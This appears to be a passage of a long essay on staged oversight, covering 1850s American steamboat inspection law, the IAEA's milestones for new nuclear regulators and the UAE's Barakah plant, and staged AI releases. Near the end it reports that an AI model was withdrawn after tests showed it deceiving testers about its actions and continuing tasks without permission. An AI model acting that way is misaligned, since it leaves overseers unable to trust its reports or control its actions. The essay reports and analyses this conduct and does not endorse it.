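Owners still paid for inspections under the act. Its fee schedule charged them $20 to $35 a year, depending on the size of the boat, although Langlois and colleagues write that the government took over the cost. The money went to the customs collector, who passed it to the Treasury, and an inspector who accepted anything beyond his salary lost his post. The reform therefore left the cost with the industry but ended inspectors' financial dependence on the owners whose boats they inspected. This distinction also matters for the company-paid assessors of modern products.

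The customs collector could not issue a passenger steamer's papers until he had evidence that it complied, which made the inspection a hold point. Inspectors who refused a certificate had to give written reasons, and the owner could appeal to the supervising inspector. Inspectors also had to check boats as they came and went during the year and could order repairs, but a master who ignored an order could keep sailing. He and the owner then became liable for any injury the defect caused to passengers. The act did not cover ferries, tugs or boats that carried only freight.

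The President appointed nine supervising inspectors, who met every year to make common rules and oversaw two-man boards in 25 customs districts. Congress hired people who already knew the machinery instead of providing the kind of training that modern nuclear inspectors receive. Many of the boiler inspectors came from steamboat engineers' associations, which had lobbied for licensing for years, partly for safety and partly to drive out untrained men who worked for lower wages. A surviving list of examination questions includes how to calculate the strength of a boiler, whether the candidate drank, and what he would do first if the water ran low.

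The new boards began work quickly. In their first three months, the Louisville inspectors certified 72 vessels and licensed 176 pilots and 263 engineers and assistants. In March 1853, the Cincinnati inspectors cited 14 people for employing unlicensed crew.

The pressure limit was harder to enforce. Western boats usually ran at 175 to 200 psi. Letters from 1853 that Bernhardt found in the Treasury's records suggest that inspectors were satisfied if they could keep a boat to 170. That was well over the legal limit, and even over the 165 psi at which they tested the strongest boilers. Alfred Guthrie, a supervising inspector and engineer who had helped shape the act, complained that he had "no power over what the local inspectors do". He soon lost his post. After the Democrats won the presidency, the Treasury replaced the supervisors in five of the nine districts. Engineers on the Great Lakes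 handed out a flyer claiming that Guthrie's successor could not start or stop a steam engine.

### How much safer the boats became

Langlois and colleagues tried to measure the effect of both laws on the western rivers. They used a list of explosions that David Denault, one of the three, had compiled for his doctoral dissertation by correcting newspaper and government accounts against directories of ships. They divided the explosions in each year from 1825 to 1860 by an estimate of person-miles, where one person-mile is one passenger or crew member carried one mile. They then fitted this equation:

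ln(explosions per million person-miles) = a + b<sub>1</sub>(year) + b<sub>2</sub> ln(age) + b<sub>3</sub> ln(crowding) + b<sub>4</sub>(law)

The year term accounts for steady improvement. Age is the average age of the fleet, a stand-in for the age of its boilers, and crowding is the average number of people aboard. The law term equals 1 from 1853 to 1860 and 0 before, so b<sub>4</sub> measures any drop beyond what the other terms explain. A second equation did the same for deaths.

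The coefficient on the 1852 law was −1.049 for explosions and −1.755 for deaths. Because the equations use logarithms, the law multiplies the predicted explosion rate by e<sup>−1.049</sup>, or 0.35, and the predicted death rate by e<sup>−1.755</sup>, or 0.17. The explosion rate was thus about 65 percent lower than the equation would otherwise predict, and the death rate about 83 percent lower. Both estimates are imprecise. Their standard errors imply 95 percent ranges of roughly 34 to 81 percent for the reduction in explosions and 42 to 95 percent for the reduction in deaths.

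As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as if the law had taken effect in other years. Using 1848 or 1850 produced no significant drop, and using 1854 or 1856 produced a weaker drop than using the true date. They also projected what would have happened if the pattern before the law had continued.

| Year | Actual explosions per million person-miles | Projected without the law | Difference |
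|---|---|---|---|
| 1853 | 0.00218 | 0.00950 | 77% lower |
| 1860 | 0.00216 | 0.00373 | 42% lower |

At the traffic levels of those years, these rates correspond to 5 explosions in 1853 against a projected 22, and 6 in 1860 against a projected 10. The gap narrows because the projected rate kept falling while the actual rate stayed roughly flat. On this reading, the law produced a large improvement early, and part of that improvement would have happened by 1860 without it.

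A similar term for the 1838 law was never statistically significant, and the paper does not print the estimates. The raw figures are less clear-cut. Multiplying the paper's rates by its traffic estimates gives 53 explosions in the five years to 1838 and 39 in the next five, although traffic had grown by two-thirds. The rate per mile fell by more than half. It had been about as low in 1831 and 1832, though that rate is based on only two explosions a year. It was also already falling over the longer run, so the law may not have caused any of the drop. Still, the finding that the 1838 act had no detectable effect depends on how much of the drop the equation attributes to the general trend.

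### Whether regulation rescued a failing system

The historian John Burke gave the best-known account of these laws in a 1966 article. In his account, an unregulated industry was failing to protect the public, and mounting deaths and scientists' arguments eventually persuaded a reluctant Congress to act. Langlois and colleagues reply that the system was not out of control. Explosions per person-mile fell by about 90% between 1825 and 1852, mostly through small improvements by boilermakers and crews. Deaths stayed high because traffic grew about fortyfold. Langlois and colleagues suggest that the government may have done more for safety by funding research and spreading the results than by regulating.

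Their claim about the trend is well supported, but their suggestion about research is much weaker because no term in their equations measures research. If the wide distribution of the Institute's findings in 1849 had changed practice quickly, a drop should have appeared from 1850, but they found no significant one. Research may have worked slowly, as part of the general improvement, but the equations cannot separate its effect from that of better workmanship.

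The law's effects also cannot be fully separated from those of new equipment and changes in ownership. Around 1850, glass water gauges became practical, wrought iron replaced cast iron in the ends of boilers, and many boats added a "doctor", a pump with its own engine that kept the boilers full while the boat was stopped at a landing. More boats also had a single owner, who had stronger reasons to supervise the crew than one of five or six partners. Some of these changes were probably under way anyway. The law encouraged others by requiring water and steam gauges and a supply of water "whether such vessel is in motion or not".

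The paper is a first draft and covers only eight full years under the new law, or nine counting 1852. Its test of whether the whole pattern changed after 1852 wrongly reports a statistic of 5.31. The paper's own figures give about 3.9, which still exceeds the threshold of 2.71. Denault's own view is also disputed, since Bernhardt cites his 1993 dissertation as showing that the inspection service could not be proved to have reduced deaths and injuries.

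Still, explosions fell sharply after the law passed. There were 103 on the western rivers in the eight years to 1852 and 47 in the next eight, even though people travelled about 70 percent more miles. It is much harder to tell which part of the law was responsible, because every district got salaries, licences and the hydrostatic test at the same time. Langlois and colleagues favour the hydrostatic test, which is plausible because it caught weak boilers before they carried passengers. The 110 psi limit looks less important if inspectors often let boats exceed it.

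### The Evans safety guard

The 1852 act settled how to test a boiler's strength but allowed a long dispute over a device meant to protect the boiler against mishandling by its engineer.

An ordinary safety valve opens when the steam pressure gets too high. Bache distrusted it because engineers could weigh it down and because he thought heat was the root cause of explosions. He wanted a device that would react to heat before the pressure became dangerous. Cadwallader Evans, a Pittsburgh inventor, spent about twenty years developing one. His safety guard held a metal stem in a cup of soft alloy placed against the flue. If the flue overheated, the alloy melted and freed the stem to turn. The cheapest model, at $20, then sounded an alarm. Models at $75 and $150 could also let out steam or put out the fire.

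The act required inspectors to see that such alloys were fitted "in a suitable manner" but did not mention Evans, and the supervising inspectors at first let local boards decide what that meant. Some boats used open tubes, in which the steam pressed directly on the alloy. The pressure squeezed out the tin and bismuth and left lead, which melted only at a much higher temperature, so the device could fail when it was needed. William Gouge, a Treasury official who had read Evans's treatise, concluded that the alloy had to be in a sealed cup. In April 1854, at the Treasury's urging, the supervising inspectors banned any design that exposed the alloy to pressure. The chemist who drafted the rule was the Treasury Secretary's son-in-law. In practice the rule favoured Evans's patented guard, and Bernhardt estimates that 300 to 400 boats carried one by 1856, about half of those on the western rivers.

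Many of the engineers who worked with the guard called it a nuisance and a humbug, and said it went off at too low a temperature. They also had reason to fear losing power suddenly, since a boat in a strong current might need all its steam to avoid the rocks. Treasury officials saw the guard as insurance against incompetent or reckless engineers, and took the complaints as proof of prejudice. The officials had some grounds for suspicion, because engineers had long tampered with safety valves, and a machine that could replace part of their judgement threatened their wages. In 1859 the government prosecuted one engineer in federal court for interfering with a guard.

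The local inspectors had a legal duty to enforce the rule, but most of the boiler inspectors were practical engineers and tended to share the crews' view. The crews were right about at least part of the problem, since the Treasury was paying chemists to correct faults in the alloy while it insisted that boats use it. The inspectors' sympathy was therefore not capture, though an outsider could easily have mistaken it for that. Not all practical men opposed the guard. Thomas Haldeman, a captain who had watched the Knoxville explode and later became an inspector, said he would gladly stand over a set of boilers fitted with one.

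Bernhardt treats the dispute as a contest over who counted as an expert. The scientists understood why an alloy under pressure would fail, and the engineers knew how the finished device behaved on a moving boat. About half the western fleet carried guards, so comparing explosions on boats with and without them would have been a fairer test than relying on either side's authority. The argument ended without a formal verdict. By the early 1860s, as the Civil War began, the inspectors had quietly stopped enforcing the rule, and the guards disappeared from the rivers.

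## Setting up the regulator before the first nuclear plant

Congress passed its steamboat laws after boats in service had begun to explode, so inspectors had to catch up with the industry. A country that wants its first nuclear power plant can set up a regulator before the plant opens, because planning and construction will take a decade or more. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body that promotes nuclear energy and publishes safety standards for it, advises governments on how to use those years.

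### Three phases and three milestones

The IAEA introduced its Milestones Approach in 2007 and revised it in 2015 and again in *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2024). The approach has three phases. In Phase 1 a country studies what nuclear power would involve, and at Milestone 1 it is ready to decide whether to go ahead. In Phase 2 it prepares to buy a plant, and at Milestone 2 it is ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract. Phase 3 covers the contract and construction, and at Milestone 3 the country is ready to operate the plant. Large plants have taken at least 10 to 15 years from the first study to operation. The IAEA expects small reactors to take less time.

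At each milestone the government reviews its progress on 19 issues, including the law, regulation, staff, finance, emergency planning and waste. Some affect safety only indirectly. For example, a reactor that supplies more than a tenth of the grid's capacity can disturb the grid's frequency if it shuts down suddenly, so engineers must study the grid before the country chooses a reactor of that size.

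Because the IAEA has no separate milestone for the start of construction, the middle column below combines what the agency expects at the beginning of Phase 3 with the work leading up to a construction licence.

| | Before inviting bids | Before construction | Before operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Parliament has passed a nuclear law and related laws, such as those on accident liability | The laws are in force, with ways of securing compliance | The country has carried out its treaty obligations |
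| Regulator | It is independent, has rules on sites, design and construction, and has staff who can review a design | It has reviewed the safety analysis and issued a licence, and can inspect the site and factories | It can inspect a running plant and respond to an emergency, and has issued an operating licence |
| Owner or operator | It knows enough to specify a plant and negotiate for it | It has a contract and financing, and can supervise the builder | It can run the plant safely by itself |
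| Workforce | Specialists who need years of training have begun it | Project managers, design reviewers and construction inspectors are at work | Operators and radiation protection staff have trained and qualified |

The law comes first because it gives the regulator its powers. The regulator has to be ready before the bids because its rules affect which designs the country can accept and what they will cost. If it writes those rules after the owner signs a contract, the supplier may have to change the design, and the owner may have to pay for the change.

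The IAEA cites estimates that preparing for a first nuclear plant, excluding hardware such as grid improvements, costs 5 to 10 percent as much as a contract for two large reactors. About 15 percent of that spending falls in Phase 2, when the country creates its regulator. All of Phase 2 therefore costs roughly 0.75 to 1.5 percent of the price of the reactors, but the government must fund it years before the plant sells any electricity.

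### When the regulator has to be ready

The IAEA's companion guide *Establishing the Safety Infrastructure for a Nuclear Power Programme* (SSG-16, 2020) deals only with safety. It recommends 197 actions and assigns each to a phase. It gives average lengths of one to three years for Phase 1, three to seven for Phase 2 and seven to ten for Phase 3. The total is 11 to 20 years, so the usual estimate of 10 to 15 is rather optimistic. The IAEA says that estimate applies "under optimum conditions".

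SSG-16 assumes the country starts with no nuclear regulator. During Phase 1 the government drafts a nuclear law and picks the regulator's future senior managers, who start learning the subject. Early in Phase 2 the legislature passes the law, and the government sets up the regulator and appoints its managers and key experts.

The managers' first big decision is how detailed to make the rules. They need to consider this before recruiting, because it affects how many staff they need and what those staff must know. Under a prescriptive approach, the regulator writes detailed technical requirements, which take a lot of work to draft and update. Under a performance-based approach, it sets safety goals and lets the operator decide how to meet them. This needs fewer rules but more expertise, since staff must judge whether an unfamiliar solution meets the goal. The American steamboat act of 1838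 set no detailed requirements, and its inspectors could not reliably judge safety without them.

A new regulator can save time by adopting the rules of the country that sells the reactor. The supplier already knows them, and its home regulator has usually licensed a similar plant. But the importing country has to understand why each rule exists and keep up with every change. If it later buys a reactor from another country, it may have to reconcile two sets of rules.

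By the end of Phase 2, the regulator should have enough competent staff to approve a site and review a design. The review begins in Phase 3, when the owner applies for a construction licence and submits a preliminary safety analysis report, which sets out the design and the case that it will be safe. Outside experts can do some of the review, but the regulator needs staff who can judge their work. It also needs to have decided on its hold points in design, manufacturing, construction and commissioning (the testing that leads up to operation).

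A new regulator may need inspectors before it has licensed construction, because manufacturers may already have started on large components. Its first inspections may therefore be at a factory abroad. At the site, SSG-16 allows either resident or visiting inspectors to carry out routine inspections, and recommends that they have a legal right to enter at any time without notice. American offshore inspectors often lacked that right in practice. The American nuclear regulator gives its recruits up to two years to qualify. At that pace, a new regulator would have to hire its first construction inspectors about two years before the first concrete was poured, and probably before the country had chosen a reactor.

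### Reviews by outside experts

A government that has never regulated a reactor may find it hard to judge its own readiness. The IAEA offers two reviews that can help. An Integrated Nuclear Infrastructure Review covers all 19 issues and everyone involved in the programme. An Integrated Regulatory Review Service mission looks more closely at the regulator and the laws it works under, and compares them with the IAEA's safety standards.

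Both kinds of IAEA review begin with a self-assessment by the country. A team of IAEA staff and experts from other countries then reads the documents and spends a week or more interviewing officials. On a regulatory mission, the team may also watch inspections. It makes recommendations and suggestions, and points out good practices that other countries might copy. The regulatory reviewers quote the standard behind each finding. They also warn against comparing countries by the number of findings, which makes sense because a more thorough team may find more faults, even in a better regulator.

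The reviews have no legal force. A country receives one only if its government asks for it, and the IAEA (2018) lets that government decide whether to act on the findings of an infrastructure review. The agency publishes the report on its website 90 days after delivering it, unless the government objects in writing. Suppliers and lenders may still want to see an unpublished report, and the IAEA suggests that suppliers and other outsiders use its milestones to assess a country's progress.

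Findings can still have a large effect on a government that wants them. In 2006 a review of radiation safety in the United Arab Emirates found that the law named five regulatory bodies without clearly defining their roles. Three years later the Emirates merged all five into one new organisation. The review was not the only reason for the change, since the government was by then planning a nuclear programme and would have needed a regulator anyway.

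### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates studied its future energy needs in 2007 and published a nuclear policy in April 2008. On 23 September 2009, a new law created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR). On 23 December, the ruler of Abu Dhabi founded the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC) to carry out the nuclear programme. Four days later, ENEC announced that a group led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation would build four reactors at Barakah. These dates come from the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011), which thirteen experts from twelve countries wrote after ten days of interviews and visits.

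FANR was therefore three months old when the country chose its reactors, and ENEC, the company that announced the choice, was four days old. Much of the selection work must have happened before ENEC legally existed, and probably before FANR did. This is hard to reconcile with the IAEA's sequence, in which a working regulator issues its safety rules before anyone bids. FANR caught up partly because the country had picked a Korean design. Korea's nuclear rules resemble those of the United States, so FANR could draw on American and IAEA guidance and still have rules that suited the reactor.

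The phases fit only roughly, because the 2008 policy still treated nuclear power as a possibility. But the comparison shows where the Emirates saved time.

| | IAEA's average | The Emirates |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1: deciding | 1–3 years | Little more than a year, to April 2008 |
| Phase 2: preparing to buy | 3–7 years | At most 20 months, to December 2009 |
| Phase 3: building and preparing to operate | 7–10 years | About 10 years, to February 2020 |

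The original plan had the first reactor in commercial operation on 1 May 2017, which would have made Phase 3 about seven years long.

#### Borrowed experts and trained nationals

FANR could not train its own experts in time, so it hired experienced foreigners, mostly from countries with established nuclear regulators. By 30 September 2011 it had 128 staff, including 27 in its nuclear safety department, which it planned to expand to 48 by the end of 2013. It also signed cooperation agreements with the Korean and American regulators, which gave it access to training and technical information.

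ENEC applied for its first construction licence on 27 December 2010. FANR hired three groups of outside firms to do about half of the review. Their share was about 18 person-years of work, so the whole review took about 36. FANR's board approved the licence on 17 July 2012, according to Emirates 24/7's *UAE approves nuclear power plant construction*. Spread evenly over the 19 months from application to approval, the review would have occupied about 23 people full time, nearly as many as the whole nuclear safety department had in 2011. Without the outside firms, FANR would have had to delay the project or neglect its other work.

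Senior FANR staff assessed the outside firms' work, and FANR, not the firms, was responsible for the final safety evaluations. It also had a chief scientist to resolve technical disputes. The reviewers were satisfied that FANR could act as an "intelligent customer", meaning a buyer who knows enough to judge the advice it pays for. According to the IAEA's *United Arab Emirates* (2022), a profile of the country's programme, more than 60 FANR staff took part in the review. Construction began on 19 July 2012, two days after the approval and less than three weeks behind schedule.

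The reviewers called FANR's dependence on foreigners a vulnerability and worried that the regulator relied on a few key individuals in some areas. They suggested targets for developing Emirati staff, though they did not think replacing every foreigner was realistic or even desirable. FANR was already recruiting young Emiratis and giving them postgraduate study, on-the-job training and experienced mentors.

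The Emirati share of FANR's staff rose from 66 percent of 241 employees in 2018, according to the annual report cited by Emirates 24/7, to 79 percent of 245 by March 2026 (Aletihad, 2026). The number of foreign staff therefore fell from about 82 to about 51. Almost three-quarters of the Emirati staff had technical jobs. FANR had also qualified more than 90 inspectors by then, and eight resident inspectors were working at Barakah in June, Aletihad (2026) reported after visiting the plant. These figures do not measure how many of the Emirati staff could lead a difficult design review, which was the reviewers' concern in 2011.

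#### The reactor that waited for its operators

The 2011 reviewers had asked whether FANR could grow fast enough to oversee such a quick project. They also asked how people would react to delays if FANR was not convinced the plant was safe. FANR's senior managers said they would not compromise safety to protect the timetable. The reviewers acknowledged that the questions were hypothetical at the time.

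ENEC and its Korean partner founded Nawah, the company that would run the reactors, in May 2016, only a year before the first reactor was due to be in commercial operation. In May 2017 ENEC postponed the start to 2018 to allow time for international assessments and for "reinforcement of operational proficiency for plant personnel", according to Nuclear Engineering International. In September the energy minister said that the reactor would definitely be running in 2018.

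FANR's director-general, Christer Viktorsson, would not promise that. In January 2018, he told journalists that the reactor was almost technically ready but that Nawah was not, and that he could not say when it would be, according to Arab News' *UAE nuclear plant operator not ready to get license yet*. He said the organisational side mattered more than the technical side. After reviewing its own readiness, Nawah moved fuel loading to late 2019 or early 2020. World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 start-up schedule revised for operator training* attributes the change to the time needed to finish training the operators and get FANR's approvals.

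The IAEA's infrastructure team arrived that June for its first review of any country in Phase 3. It made ten recommendations and seven suggestions, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes UAE nuclear infrastructure review*, and told the operator to finish preparing for operation. It also praised FANR for requesting a report on operational readiness. But the decision to postpone predated the review, and only FANR could withhold the licence.

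FANR certified individual operators as well as licensing the company, and the plant could not get its operating licence without certified operators. The first 15 had completed a three-year training programme, according to World Nuclear News' *First Barakah operators receive regulatory certification*. Nawah received the licence on 17 February 2020 (ENEC, 2020). By then FANR had spent almost five years on the 14,000-page application, carried out more than 185 inspections and made about 2,000 requests for further information, according to its figures in World Nuclear News' *Barakah 1 receives operating licence*. Nawah loaded the fuel in March, the reactor started up at the end of July, and commercial operation began in April 2021, nearly four years later than planned.

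The government had celebrated the completion of construction in March 2018, almost two years before FANR issued the licence. Commissioning tests filled some of that time. Technical problems may also have contributed, since the public explanations all came from the owner, the operator and the regulator, who had good reason to describe the delay as caution. But FANR withheld the licence even though a finished reactor is expensive to leave idle and a minister had publicly promised a date, and a weak regulator would have found it much easier to give way.

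The hurried start of the Emirates' nuclear program may have contributed to its late finish, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The IAEA now advises owners to start recruiting during Phase 2 for posts that need long training. In the Emirates, Phase 2 lasted less than two years, and the owner, ENEC, did not exist until the last few days of the phase. But ENEC then had more than seven years to prepare operators before the plant's original starting date.

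FANR licensed the second reactor in March 2021, the third in June 2022 and the fourth in November 2023. In 2023 it carried out 33 nuclear safety inspections at Barakah, using resident inspectors and headquarters staff, according to Zawya's summary of its annual report.

### When the regulator falls behind

The IAEA acknowledges that the regulator has lagged behind the rest of the nuclear programme in some newcomer countries, which it does not name. It therefore wants governments to give the regulator high priority, and warns that small reactors will leave even less time to develop one because they are quicker to build.

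A new regulator can easily fall behind the plant's owner. The owner has a contract, a construction schedule and lenders to repay, while the regulator has only a budget request, and both need the same scarce engineers. The regulator also needs much of its expertise earlier, because it has to write rules and review a design before the owner has anything to operate. If it is not ready when the application arrives, it must delay the project, rely heavily on outsiders, or approve a design it does not understand.

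India set up a separate nuclear regulator only in 1983, fourteen years after its first nuclear power station, at Tarapur, began operating. It already had plenty of trained engineers when Tarapur opened, but no separate body that could tell the department running its reactors to stop. The Emirates built up technical capacity in nearly the opposite order. It had a separate regulator almost eleven years before its first reactor started up, but at first had to staff it largely with foreigners. India's dates show that a country can operate a reactor for years without completing the IAEA's sequence, but they cannot on their own show that Tarapur was less safe as a result.

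### Whether the sequence makes plants safer

The IAEA describes its recommendations as expert opinion, not a consensus of all its member states. The recommendations draw on experience in earlier programmes and on lessons from reviews and the Fukushima accident. But the agency does not compare accident records in countries that followed the sequence with those in countries that did not. Such a comparison would tell us very little at present, because by June 2024 only two countries that had developed their programmes with the Milestones Approach had begun operating reactors.

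Serious accidents are so rare that, with so few plants, it would take decades to tell good oversight from good luck. Barakah's four reactors had accumulated about 20 reactor-years by early December 2026, counting from the date of each operating licence. If serious accidents happened at a rate of r per reactor-year, the chance of having none in that time would be e<sup>−20r</sup>. Even at one accident every 100 reactor-years, which no regulator would tolerate, that chance would be about 82 percent.

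If a country that followed the IAEA's approach had safer reactors, it would be hard to know how much of this was due to the order in which it set up its institutions. The IAEA assumes that a country starts with a stable political, economic and social environment, and a government with the money and patience to spend 10 to 15 years on preparation probably has other advantages too, such as good universities and reliable contractors. The IAEA is also not a neutral judge of its own approach, since its statute requires it to seek to "accelerate and enlarge" the contribution of atomic energy.

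Some steps have to come in a fixed order, because a regulator needs reviewers before it can review a design and a law before it can punish a violation. It is much less certain that Phase 2 should take at least three years, or that a country must make progress on all 19 issues before it invites bids. The Emirates spent less than two years on Phase 2 and still ended up with a regulator willing to refuse a licence.

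Researchers could learn more from frequent events than from accidents. They could compare how many design changes newcomer countries made after signing a contract, how many construction faults their inspectors caught before the builder did, and how long finished reactors waited for qualified operators. The IAEA carried out 19 infrastructure reviews between its 2015 and 2024 revisions. The published reports would be a reasonable place to start, although the sample would exclude governments that objected to publication.

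## Releasing a technology in stages

After Barakah's first reactor received its operating licence, the operator spent more than a year loading the fuel, starting the first chain reaction and raising the power in steps. Drug companies similarly test new medicines on progressively larger groups of people, and AI developers have begun giving their strongest models to a few users first. A stage gate is a hold point between steps where someone reviews the results so far and decides whether to continue.

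A working stage gate needs a criterion, evidence, someone competent to judge that evidence, and the power to refuse. The criterion must be written down before the results arrive, because people who badly want to proceed can usually persuade themselves to accept any result. The evidence must come from the stage just finished and bear on the risks of the next. The person judging it must be able to tell a good result from a lucky or misleading one. A bad result must be enough to stop the release, even when money and reputations are at stake. Without all this, a staged release can still limit harm by keeping the first group small, but its stages only set when the release expands.

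### Starting up a reactor

Before anyone loads fuel into a new reactor, engineers calculate how the core should behave and set an acceptable range for each measurement in their test procedures. In the most common type of reactor, a crane then lowers the fuel assemblies one at a time into water containing boron, which absorbs neutrons. Detectors count neutrons throughout, so operators can tell whether the core is closer to a chain reaction than it should be.

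Let k be the average number of neutrons in the next generation that each neutron leads to. When k is below 1, every chain reaction dies out, but a small neutron source keeps starting new ones. The number of neutrons settles at

M = 1/(1 − k)

times what the source would supply alone. That is 10 times at k = 0.90, 20 times at 0.95 and 100 times at 0.99. After loading the fuel, operators withdraw the control rods or dilute the boron a little, wait for the count to settle and plot 1/M. The points fall towards zero as k approaches 1, so a line through them predicts when the chain reaction will sustain itself. If the prediction falls outside the permitted range, the operators stop and find out why. Few other technologies give such a reliable forecast of the next step from the last one.

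The reactor then stays at a few percent of full power or less while engineers measure how strongly the control rods and temperature affect the chain reaction. They raise the power only after these measurements, typically pausing near 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent to test the cooling and controls. A core that has barely run contains few radioactive fission products and gives off little heat after shutdown, so an early mistake does much less damage. But start-up tests can't find corrosion or metal fatigue, which take years to develop.

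A nuclear plant's managers approve each increase in reactor power, and the regulator can hold the reactor at its current level. In the 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave some plants a first licence that capped them at 5 percent of full power. Seabrook, in New Hampshire, received one in 1989 and didn't get permission to exceed the cap until 1990.

### Testing a drug in people

An American company that wants to try a new drug on people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results and a plan for the trial. The FDA has 30 days to object, and the trial cannot start if it does. The drug normally goes through three phases of trials before the company can apply to sell it.

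| Phase | Typical number of people | Main question | Rarest side effect it has a 95% chance of showing |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 20 to 100 | What dose can people tolerate? | About 1 in 33 |
| II | Up to several hundred | Does the drug seem to work? | About 1 in 100 |
| III | 300 to 3,000 | Does it beat a placebo or an existing treatment? | About 1 in 1,000 |

The last column assumes trials of 100, 300 and 3,000 people, all taking the drug. If half the volunteers in the largest trial take a placebo, only 1,500 take the drug, and the limit is nearer 1 in 500.

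A drug trial's protocol states beforehand which outcome will decide success and how the company will analyse it. FDA doctors and statisticians then examine the results themselves, and the company cannot sell the drug without the agency's approval. Drug trials therefore meet the requirements for a stage gate, but only because the FDA employs people who can redo a company's analysis.

Even a very small stage can harm more people than necessary if nobody waits for the first results. In March 2006, doctors in London gave an experimental antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy volunteers about ten minutes apart. All six became critically ill within hours, though they survived. If the doctors had waited a day after the first dose, they would have harmed one person instead of six. European regulators now advise waiting after the first volunteer's dose before treating the next.

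### What a small stage can miss

Suppose that a fault strikes a fraction p of uses, independently each time. The chance of seeing it at least once in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

If a fault occurs in one use in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 uses has about a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.9999<sup>1,000</sup>) of revealing it. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 30,000 uses, or, as a rule of thumb for any rare fault, about 3/p uses, where p is the probability of the fault in each use.

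| Uses in the stage | Fault in 1 of 100 uses | 1 of 1,000 | 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 26% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 30,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

A company that tries its product 1,000 times will probably miss a fault that occurs once in 10,000 uses. If customers then use the product a million times a day, the fault will occur about 100 times a day. The trial limited harm, since the expected number of failures during it was only 0.1, but the company learned almost nothing about this fault from it. Somebody therefore has to keep monitoring the product after the general release, and the company has to be able to withdraw it.

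A fault can cause harm during a trial without researchers recognising it. Suppose that 1 percent of patients would have a heart attack during a trial without the drug, and the drug raises this to 1.2 percent. With 1,500 people in each group, researchers would expect 18 heart attacks in the drug group and 15 in the other, a difference that chance could easily produce. They would need about 43,000 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result.

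An AI model can accumulate many uses quickly. Twenty companies would reach 30,000 uses in 12 days if each used the model only 125 times a day. The bigger problem is that early uses may not resemble later ones. A trusted company writing software has no reason to try the tricks a criminal would use to get around the model's safeguards. Once someone publishes a trick that works, users can trigger at will a fault that had seemed to affect one use in 10,000.

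### Stages inside the AI companies

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected institutions access to Claude Mythos Preview, a new model with strong hacking abilities. As Tom's Hardware explains, this gave the institutions time to prepare for a general release. In June it released Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, to the public and Mythos 5 to approved organisations.

Unlike the first phase of a drug trial, the restricted release served to give defenders a head start in repairing their software, which would reduce the harm that later models could do. It did not necessarily show that those models were safe. Evidence on Fable's safeguards came from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), its staff, private organisations, the US government and Britain's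 AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours on this in total. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

Anthropic argued that its defences made Fable's risks comparable to those of models already on the market. That is a weak criterion, because applying it requires first deciding how risky those models are. Anthropic also made the release decision itself.

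OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes more formal gates, with a safety review before a model advances to each of three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees and release to outsiders. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) had already set some of the criteria by defining High and Critical levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until safeguards have "sufficiently" reduced the risk, and a model at the Critical level also needs such safeguards during development. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI therefore still decides for itself how good the required safeguards must be.

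OpenAI showed that it can refuse a release when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in late September 2026, a day before its annual developers' conference (*OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*, Israel National News). *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the commentator Zvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained why. In tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done, and it continued with tasks without asking permission.

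OpenAI gave up fairly little by this refusal, though, because the predecessor was less than a month old and the company hoped to train later versions from the same base model. It would be stronger evidence if the company turned down a model that it badly needed to sell.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop classified benchmarks for AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can work with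 officials to choose those partners.

All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorise a licence or permit requirement for new models. The government therefore cannot use the order's 30 days to block a developer, whatever it finds, whereas the FDA can stop a trial by objecting within its own 30 days.

The order also deals only with hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at cyberattacks would not qualify.

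The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that coverage could have gaps if major developers decline to take part, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order does not make clear what resources agencies will have for the technical work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch its mistakes. It also recommends that the government publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

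The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the August deadline. Constantin reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House had still not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

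Keeping the benchmarks secret makes sense, since developers could train their models to pass a published test and attackers could learn from it. The reason for keeping the framework's procedures secret is less clear. Unless the procedures are published, outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply the same criterion to every company, or whether they chose it before they saw the results.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

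The government intervened before the framework was in place. On 12 June, within days of the release of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using the models without a licence. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

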